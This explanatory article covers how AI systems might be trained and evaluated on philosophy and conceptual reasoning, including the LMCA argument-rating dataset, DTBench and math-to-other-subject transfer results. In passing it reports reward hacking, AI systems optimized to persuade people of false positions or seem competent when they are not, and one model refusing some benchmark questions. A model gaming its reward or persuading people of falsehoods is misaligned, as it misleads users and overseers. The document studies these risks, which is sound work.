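# Training AI systems to be good at philosophy and conceptual reasoning

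## What is to be trained, and why there is no ready reward

The largest language models, which are AI systems that produce text, now write software and solve olympiad mathematics. Some researchers have begun to ask how to make them as good at philosophy, including ethics, the theory of rational choice, and arguments about what minds are and how societies should handle powerful AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would be useful because people hope AI systems will help them plan for the risks of AI, and much of that planning consists of argument about questions that no experiment will settle in time.

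In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question *conceptual* if it has roughly two properties. First, it has no realistically accessible ground truth (an independently established correct answer to check an output against) and no widely accepted method for settling it. Second, people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Free will, consciousness and most of ethics qualify. The Riemann hypothesis does not, although nobody knows whether it is true, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either, since there are accepted ways to find out. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while what properties a voting rule ought to have is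 a conceptual one.

Skill at these questions is easy to confuse with skill at writing about them. One argument that Cooper and colleagues collected claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Here, in paraphrase, are two replies to it:

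> The first premise already contains an "ought", so the argument does not get from facts to morals.

> The second premise is a moral claim in disguise. If all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

Both replies are short and fluent, and three expert raters scored both as clear. On the overall scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the first reply 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. The first reply is wrong because the fact that Dahlia holds a certain belief is a fact about Dahlia, whatever the belief is about. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, nevertheless rated the first reply 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Its explanation, that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", sounds philosophical but repeats the reply's mistake.

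Philosophical ability is the ability to find the flaw, the distinction or the counterexample, while eloquence lets someone write as if they had found it. A training method that does not distinguish between the two could do harm. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* raises the worry that training for philosophy would make models better at persuading people of false positions, because it is so hard to tell whether a position is correct.

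### How a model learns, and where the reward comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. The model picks up facts and styles this way, along with good and bad habits of argument, since the collection presumably contains plenty of both. The later stages are called post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to them.

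Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs supplied by people. This works only to the extent that people can write the examples.

Reinforcement learning drops that requirement. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the reward is set. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. This method applies to any subject on which people have preferences, including philosophy, but it rewards predicted approval. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a learned reward only approximates correctness, and that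 training against it drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct, a common problem called reward hacking.

The other source of reward is a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,y^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\mathrm{verify}(y,y^*)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

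Here $q$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y^*$ is its known answer, and $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$. The function "verify" typically returns 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The last term penalizes the model for straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

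A program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known value, and can grade code by running it against a set of tests. It checks only the result, so nobody has to show the model how to get there, and the model discovers methods by trying them (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Software suits this especially well, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), because compilers and tests respond quickly and developers can copy, reset and rerun a test environment thousands of times.

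These checks are imperfect. A correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison, and a wrong program can pass a test suite because the tests cover only a fraction of possible inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the reward need not be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task. Philosophy needs a reward that meets this standard, which does not require certainty. The obstacle is that nobody can specify $y^*$ for a question such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

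Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, offers a more detailed way to see what is missing. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The check tracks quality closely.
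5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked by how good they are.

Conceptual questions fail Wei's first criterion by definition. They also fail the second, fast checking, because Cooper and colleagues report that an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique, even when the critique and its target are short. The third, checking at scale, is out of reach for as long as people do the checking. The fourth, low noise, is uncertain because expert ratings are somewhat subjective. The fifth, ranking answers by quality, looks achievable because experts can put several objections to the same position in order of merit. The second and third failures would disappear if a model could rate critiques as well as an expert.

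Wei's law is a generalization from the history of AI benchmarks, and nobody has measured the proportionality it asserts, though more recent observations fit it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 that agents were "exceptionally strong" on problems where "progress is cheap to verify and many approaches can be tried cheaply". Cooper and colleagues contrast this remark with METR's finding that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. METR based the remark on public anecdotes, which it found consistent with its own results on a test called MirrorCode, so it is better read as a pattern that informed observers have noticed than as a measurement.

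### The comparison with hands

In January 2024 Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, published *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a comparison that still frames much of this discussion. Image generators at the time could draw attractive landscapes but drew people with six fingers. Wei Dai listed the usual explanations: hands take many poses, a flat picture shows only part of a hand, most hands in the training images are tiny, and developers had not gathered enough good pictures of them.

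He then gave three reasons why hands would probably not stay hard. Developers can take more photographs of them. People understand the anatomy explicitly enough to build it into a program. And anybody can see at a glance when a hand is wrong, so developers learn quickly whether a fix has worked.

Philosophy is hard for AI for the same reasons that generating hands was: good examples are scarce, a lot of unhelpful text is labeled "philosophy", and the subject makes up a small part of the training data. But Wei Dai argues that the remedies for hands aren't available for philosophy. Good philosophy is slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit account of what philosophers do when they do it well, and success is hard to recognize. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* names the lack of a working definition as the main obstacle to automating philosophy. Hands did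 improve, as the comparison implied. Wei Dai later noted under his post that generated hands had "gotten a lot better", though leading models at the time still miscounted the fingers in a picture.

A commenter asked Wei Dai about an ambiguity in "scarce data". It could mean that good examples exist and competent people can recognize them, but that gathering them takes work. Or it could mean that people cannot reliably tell good philosophy from bad, in which case it is unclear that there is anything to gather. Wei Dai answered that he gave some credence to each. Money and patience would solve the first problem, but training on more examples would not solve the second. Cooper and colleagues bet on an intermediate possibility, that experts can judge arguments fairly well even where they cannot judge conclusions. The Aunt Dahlia ratings slightly support this, though the case is an easy one because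 everyone can see the logical slip once somebody points it out.

Another commenter under the same post doubted that philosophy deserves separate treatment. The commenter argued that training on human approval favours outputs that look good but are bad, in economic policy as much as in ethics, and suggested working on accurate reward in general, which would help philosophy too. The commenter also argued that people would notice if their AI systems were philosophically incompetent and would decline to give them power. Wei Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies, but humans may have no defence against AI systems optimized to persuade them of bad philosophy. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, he added that the dangerous case is a model that seems to have improved but has not, because people would start to trust it.

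The commenter is right about the structure of the problem, and most of the methods that researchers propose for philosophy are general methods for supplying accurate rewards. But the reply falls short on how to test them. To find out whether such a method works, researchers try it on questions whose answers eventually become known, such as economic forecasts. A method can pass every such test and still fail on ethics, where no later event will reveal the failure.

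A bolder objection is that philosophy is not special. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) explores the implications of Williamson's views. Williamson, an Oxford logician, holds that philosophy differs much less from other sciences than philosophers suppose. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences can also automate philosophy. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be correct. One commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, it has nothing remotely like set theory in mathematics or the formal theory of induction in science. The challenge is fair, but it shows only that people understand philosophy poorly so far.

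### Being able to and being disposed to

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *capability* from *disposition*, either of which training might fail to produce. A model has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does that kind of philosophy when the occasion arises. His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI system will constantly have to choose how to talk to people whose reactions it can predict, and it will have to extend the human concept of manipulation to cases that no human has encountered, including some that it could not explain to a human.

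Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI systems to become capable of philosophy by default. He reasons that a system better than humans at everything would be better at philosophy too, and would know how humans would extend their own concepts. He grants that this may happen too late if people need the help early. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog supports the expectation that capability will come by default with an analogy to evolution, which never selected humans for correct views on time or free will but still gave them philosophical ability along with general intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that better reasoning might only make a set of beliefs more coherent, without correcting a wrong starting point.

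Carlsmith worries more about disposition, because a system can know how humans would reason without reasoning that way. He tentatively gives two reasons why philosophy may be unusually hard in this respect. First, human ethics may be partly peculiar to humans. Teaching it would then be more like bringing someone up in a culture, and the rest of training might not push a model the same way. By contrast, alien species would plausibly converge on similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, because those judgments can be checked against reality, so training on other subjects may push a model toward those methods. Second, philosophy lacks the feedback available in a field like futurism, where a developer can grade forecasts about last year. In ethics, one can watch opinion change and consensus form, but that doesn't show whether the consensus is right.

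There is a little evidence that today's failures are partly of the second kind. Cooper and colleagues describe the Aunt Dahlia error as typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt could get models to reason far more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these errors, so the models had some ability they weren't using. A reward that gives the same score for finding a flaw as for merely sounding as if one has been found does not train a model to use that ability.

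Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay in January 2026, thought it was too hopeful. He doubted that human evaluations are safe when a superhuman optimizer is working against them, and said a model might look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of the skill. He also objected to using human philosophy as the target, because philosophers disagree so widely that much of it must be wrong, and because developers would have to choose between imposing one tradition on everybody and reproducing all the disagreements.

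With no $y^*$ to check against, training has to draw on other signals. The main candidates are these:

- Examples of expert reasoning for the model to imitate. Carlsmith would especially like records of people extending a principle to a live case, which academic papers seldom contain.
- Expert ratings of arguments, in place of verdicts on conclusions. The LMCA dataset of Cooper and colleagues is a collection of these.
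- Scores from a judge model that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes such scoring as a way to make the implicit demands of an open-ended task explicit.
- The outcome of a debate between two models before a weaker judge, or the combined answers to smaller questions that a weaker judge can handle.
- Consistency. A model that thinks "A and B" more probable than "A" has made an error, whatever the truth about A. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls checks of this general type one-sided: failing one is evidence of a mistake, and passing certifies nothing. The search for reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements about cases come to fit one another, extends the same idea.
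- Success on questions that do have answers. Bentham's Bulldog credits Carl Shulman with a plan to train AI systems on different methods of reasoning, see which method does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust it on the rest. The plan fails if moral questions turn on starting intuitions that no checkable question ever tests.

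## Choosing what to measure: the quality of arguments

To train a model to reason better about philosophy, researchers need a way to tell whether it has improved. Cooper and colleagues propose measuring how well a model judges arguments, without taking a position on which conclusions are true.

They reason that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is, provided they know what it is responding to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, since most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Or he could object that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. Nobody has to know whether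 utilitarianism is true to see that the trolley objection is more central, or that the infinity objection is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. But if Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection would be almost irrelevant. And if she had already admitted that her theory has counterintuitive results, merely citing the trolley case would be a weak objection.

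Cooper and colleagues say that they can't easily give a theoretical justification for this. They point instead to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments. Few of the big debates have ended, but both sides usually agree that many of the same arguments are important. That is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how far it succeeds. Testing whether they also agree on how far it succeeds requires ratings from several people.

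### The LMCA dataset

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset contains positions (texts that assert or defend a view), critiques of those positions, and expert ratings of the critiques. The September 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

For the 2025 version, the team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from other datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates. A further 68 were written mostly by language models, and the team wrote 27 by hand. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

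Models also wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated a large number, had its best model judges rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed on. It also added some that the judges rated highly, whether or not they deserved it. The model-written critiques are therefore more likely to fool a model than a random sample.

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Here are the ratings for the two replies to the Aunt Dahlia argument. According to the weak reply, the premise about what Dahlia believes contains a hidden "ought", while according to the strong reply, the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

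| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Weak reply: experts | Weak reply: Claude Opus 4 | Strong reply: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
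| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Claude Opus 4 agreed with the experts on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, four criteria that a reader can mostly judge without checking whether the argument works. It was badly wrong on the other three.

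Centrality and strength have a fairly exact meaning in terms of credence, or degree of belief. For somebody who fully accepts the position, centrality is the fraction $c$ by which their credence in it would fall if they learned that the attacked claims were false. Strength is the fraction $s$ by which the critique lowers their credence in those claims. The product $cs$ measures how much of the position the critique refutes. For example, suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so that Z is 75% likely. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a reduction of a third, so a critique aimed only at X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

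Raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between strength and centrality. If a critique shows that a voting rule violates an unimportant criterion, one rater might call it strong but peripheral, and another might call it central but weak. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of the two scores. To give an overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

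Several of the rubric's rules guard against critiques that merely sound good. Raters give no strength to an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject dualism." They generally give none to a complaint that the position fails to justify its claims, unless the critique identifies which claims and why. A sentence about "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight if it names no complexity. If a position is ambiguous, raters focus on the plausible reading under which the critique does worst, so attacking a convenient interpretation gains little.

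Rating a short pair of texts takes the 5 to 15 minutes already mentioned, and some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the announcement of the first release. At ten minutes each, rating all 1,461 current critiques once would take one person about 240 hours.

When two experts give very different ratings, they discuss the case. An expert who has overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, can add a revised rating and note the reason. The original rating stays in the dataset, so other researchers can see how much the discussion changed. Emery Cooper, the main rater, also rechecks her biggest disagreements with the strongest model judges. This could bias the human ratings toward the verdicts of the models they are supposed to test. In one trial, however, the team had the impression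 that rechecking helped much more than seeing the models' verdicts did.

### Turning ratings into a score

To test a model, researchers ask it to rate the same critiques and compare its ratings with the experts'. Averaging the squared differences, the obvious method, works badly because it weights large mistakes so heavily that an unsure judge does best by giving ratings near the average. In 2025 only a few of the best models beat the strategy of giving every critique the dataset's average overall rating, a little over 0.3.

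Cooper and colleagues therefore use a *weighted pairwise ranking error*. Take two critiques $i$ and $j$ of the same position, where the expert's overall ratings are $r_i > r_j$ and the model's are $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$. The loss on the pair is

$$\ell_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat r_i>\hat r_j\\ \tfrac12(r_i-r_j) & \text{if } \hat r_i=\hat r_j\\ r_i-r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i<\hat r_j\end{cases}$$

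They average this over the pairs of critiques for each position, then over positions. A model is penalized only slightly for reversing the order of two critiques that the expert found nearly equal, which is sensible because such small differences may be noise.

For the Aunt Dahlia pair, Emery Cooper gave the strong reply 1.00 and the weak one 0.00, so a model can lose up to 1.00. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak reply 0.9. If it gave the strong reply 0.8, it would have the order backwards and lose 1.00. If it gave both replies 0.9, it would lose 0.50. If it gave the strong reply 0.95, it would lose nothing, even though it would still have rated a worthless argument 0.9.

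A second measure in the same paper catches that mistake, because it compares the ratings themselves. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the expert's rating and the model's, the loss on one critique is

$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}|+0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

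If the expert gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss counts only the clarity and overall ratings. On the weak reply, Claude Opus 4's loss against Emery Cooper's ratings is $0.5\times0.9+0.2\times0.9+0.1\times1.0=0.73$. Its average loss over the dataset was 0.242, so this was an unusually large error.

GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. If each pair counts in proportion to its gap, random ratings put half of the pairs in the wrong order on average, and GPT-5 put somewhat less than a quarter in the wrong order.

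The current LMCA score uses a third measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, reports it as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model isn't penalized for rating every critique too high by the same amount, but it gets no credit if it gives them all the same rating. Because the correlation pools critiques of different positions, a model might earn part of its score by recognizing which kinds of text tend to be weak. The 2025 figures are not comparable with the current ones.

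### How far to trust the ratings

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the current 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques, fewer than half, can have more than one rating. A high LMCA score therefore mostly means agreement with one person, and how useful it is depends on whether other competent people would agree with her.

There is decent evidence that they would. On the 209 critiques that both she and Caspar Oesterheld had rated in 2025, his average loss against her first ratings was 0.139 on the second measure, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters, who shared 103 and 127 critiques with her, had losses of 0.151 and 0.159, while GPT-5's losses on the same critiques were again slightly above 0.2. The experts' ratings were clearly closer to hers than those of the best model of the time, though the difference wasn't enormous.

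Cooper and colleagues also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two others rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. The group then discussed the ratings for 7 to 8 hours, under instructions to change a rating only for reasons about the argument itself. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

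Agreement after eight hours of discussion is weak evidence on its own, because groups can converge for bad reasons. The raters' earlier ratings are better evidence, and they were already closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. In the most relevant result, the raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is what the approach predicts, although one case can't establish it.

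The test also showed that first ratings can be noisy. Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, near the top of the range, and rechecking reduced this to 0.077. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because she had rated many of the pairs under older versions of the rubric and did not know which pairs were in the test, while the other raters usually did. Still, a critique that one person has rated once deserves less confidence than the final agreement suggests.

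Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In the first, the position was that poverty does not make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters could not agree on how compelling the comparison was. In the second, the position was a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in housing, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending on whether the rater thought the proposal already accounted for this obvious point. In the third, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible.

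Differences of interpretation caused much more trouble than differences of intuition. This is good news for the method, because clearer texts would fix differences of interpretation. But the four people who rated the whole test set are all authors of the paper, and they may share intuitions that other philosophers lack. Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have produced a different result.

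A separate problem is that the source of a critique reveals a lot about its quality. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by detecting such differences. They hide the source from the raters, but an expert can often recognize model-written text.

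An untrained model does not seem to exploit this shortcut. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, among critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. A judge that had learned to mark down model-written text would have overrated those less often, not more. Part of the reason may be that the team had deliberately included critiques that model judges overrate. The shortcut is a bigger danger once a developer trains a judge on LMCA, because the training could teach it. In the same post, a trained judge kept its improvement when the critiques were paraphrased, so the improvement did not come from memorized wording, but it could still depend on other cues that survive paraphrasing.

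### Newcomb's problem and DTBench

Another way to measure philosophical skill is to ask questions that have right answers, on a subject where experts disagree about the fundamentals. DTBench does this for decision theory, the theory of rational choice. Its questions derive from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already guessed what you will do, and the opaque box contains the million only if the predictor guessed that you would take it alone.

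Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking one box is $0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$990{,}000$, and that of taking both is $0.01\times\$1{,}000{,}000+\$1{,}000=\$11{,}000$. On this theory you should take one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. Your choice can't change whether the money is there, and taking both boxes gets you an extra \$1,000 either way, so on this theory you should take both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that decades of debate about such problems have produced no consensus.

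DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of the 537 questions, 130 concern a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no objectively right answers. Epoch AI excludes these from its accuracy figure. The other 407 test capability.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both attitude and capability questions from a set of Newcomb-like questions. One attitude question is about two exact copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

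To see how that can have a right answer, suppose Alice follows evidential decision theory. Once she sees what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no more evidence about their contents, so she will take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. If she can't see, her choice is evidence about the contents, so she will take only one box and will probably find the million in it. She should therefore wear the mask. Anybody can follow this reasoning without deciding whether evidential decision theory is correct.

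Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect reasoner should score at or near 100%. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, got 98%, which leaves very little room to tell the best models apart.

The capability questions test whether a model can work out what a decision theory implies, which is a skill a good decision theorist needs. Strictly speaking, they aren't conceptual questions, because they have answers. A model could get them all right without being able to tell which theory to follow.

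Scoring the attitude questions wouldn't fill that gap, because experts disagree about the answers and because a model's preference between decision theories can apparently shift as a side effect of training for something else. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four open models to dislike gambling with resources. Agreement with evidential decision theory fell somewhat in all four models and agreement with causal decision theory rose in three, while performance on LMCA barely changed.

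### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine these benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of it and the DTBench capability questions 20%. The remaining 20% is ACCoRD, a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another. A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means the highest possible score on every part.

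No model should reach 100, because the human ratings contain noise. The team estimates from the agreement between experts that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. The ceilings on the other two parts are at or near 100, so the ceiling on the whole index is about $0.6\times85+0.2\times100+0.2\times100=91$.

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely extrapolate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. They post scores for newer models on the index's website.

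The index may not measure anything besides general ability. In the 2025 paper, newer and larger models were usually better judges of arguments, as they are on other benchmarks. That is mildly reassuring, since a test on which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-5 would be hard to believe, but it would also happen if LMCA measured only general intelligence. The August 2026 results are slightly more informative, because Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. The comparison is less clear for Fable 5, because it refused some questions and the team used Opus 5's answers in their place.

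Outsiders can't easily check any of this, since they have to request access to LMCA. The team works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and built the index with Anthropic, whose model ranked first.

### From good arguments to true conclusions

Even a perfect judge of arguments might not reach true conclusions. Cooper and colleagues reply that people typically arrive at their philosophical views by constructing and considering arguments, so being better at evaluating them should help. This is plausible, but LMCA tests only one critique at a time. A person could rate every objection to utilitarianism accurately and still not know how to weigh them all against the case in its favour. Judging critiques also doesn't show that a model can think of a good one itself, and the team hopes to add a test of that to the index.

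The method doesn't entirely avoid judging conclusions. Some positions rest openly on a contested claim, for instance that one ought to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If a critique just denies the claim, the rater has to take a side. A subtler case is a position that compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Selecting the embryo arguably doesn't, because a different child would otherwise have been born. Many people find this view intuitive, so the critique looks strong at first, but a rater who considers the well-known arguments against the view will give the critique a lower score. The raters tried to strike a balance, but didn't always agree on what the right balance was.

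Finally, the score measures agreement with experts, so it can't show that a model is better than they are. Such a model would lose points wherever it was right and the raters were wrong. This matters little while models are well below the ceiling, but by the team's extrapolation they may get close to it soon. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues planned to add harder arguments and more second ratings to keep the ceiling above the models' scores. Both would make LMCA useful for longer, but it would still measure agreement with the raters.

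## How much comes from training on mathematics, logic and forecasting

AI systems may not need special training for philosophy, because skill at questions with definite answers may carry over to philosophical ones. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen since late 2024, even though research on reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly dealt with mathematics and code. Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions worse than PhD students but better than most undergraduates.

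The rising scores can't show how much training on mathematics, logic and forecasting helps with philosophy, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and much else. A better test is to train a model on one subject, keep everything else the same, and test it on other subjects.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this test on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had gone through pretraining only. They used about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce worked solutions, which a larger model had written and which ended in the right answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer and no solutions to imitate. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

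| Test | Subject | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

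Both methods improved performance in competition mathematics about equally, but fine-tuning damaged much of the model's other abilities. More than 20 open models from other developers showed a similar pattern.

This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts attempts the model already makes, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing word by word. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for a resignation email and compared each word fragment with the original model's predictions. Only 14 fragments had changed rank in the reinforcement-learning copy, compared with 158 in the fine-tuned copy. Those 158 included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the fine-tuned model had learned to use when working through mathematics problems.

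Some of the improvement after reinforcement learning on mathematics probably comes from the model learning to answer in the expected form, not from better general reasoning. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in that form, which may be why this one started at 10.0 on CoQA.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, largely avoided this problem by choosing models that could already follow instructions. They compared 18 models that had received extra reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the subjects covered by the extra training and fell by 3.19 points on other subjects. Results varied widely between models. One coding model lost 23.31 points outside coding, while a mathematics model called DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere.

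Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model themselves, each on 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither improved performance on law, finance or medicine. They call reasoning in those subjects *unstructured*, meaning that it follows no fixed sequence of logical steps and requires interpreting and weighing conflicting evidence. Philosophy seems closer to these subjects than to algebra. Training on unstructured subjects improved performance on mathematics and code but not reliably on other unstructured subjects, so a model trained on legal reasoning might be no better at ethics. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, however, and much larger ones may behave differently.

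### Why some subjects benefit and others don't

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting what a program will output) and reading tables. They then trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each subject and tested every copy on all six. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. The pattern was very similar for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

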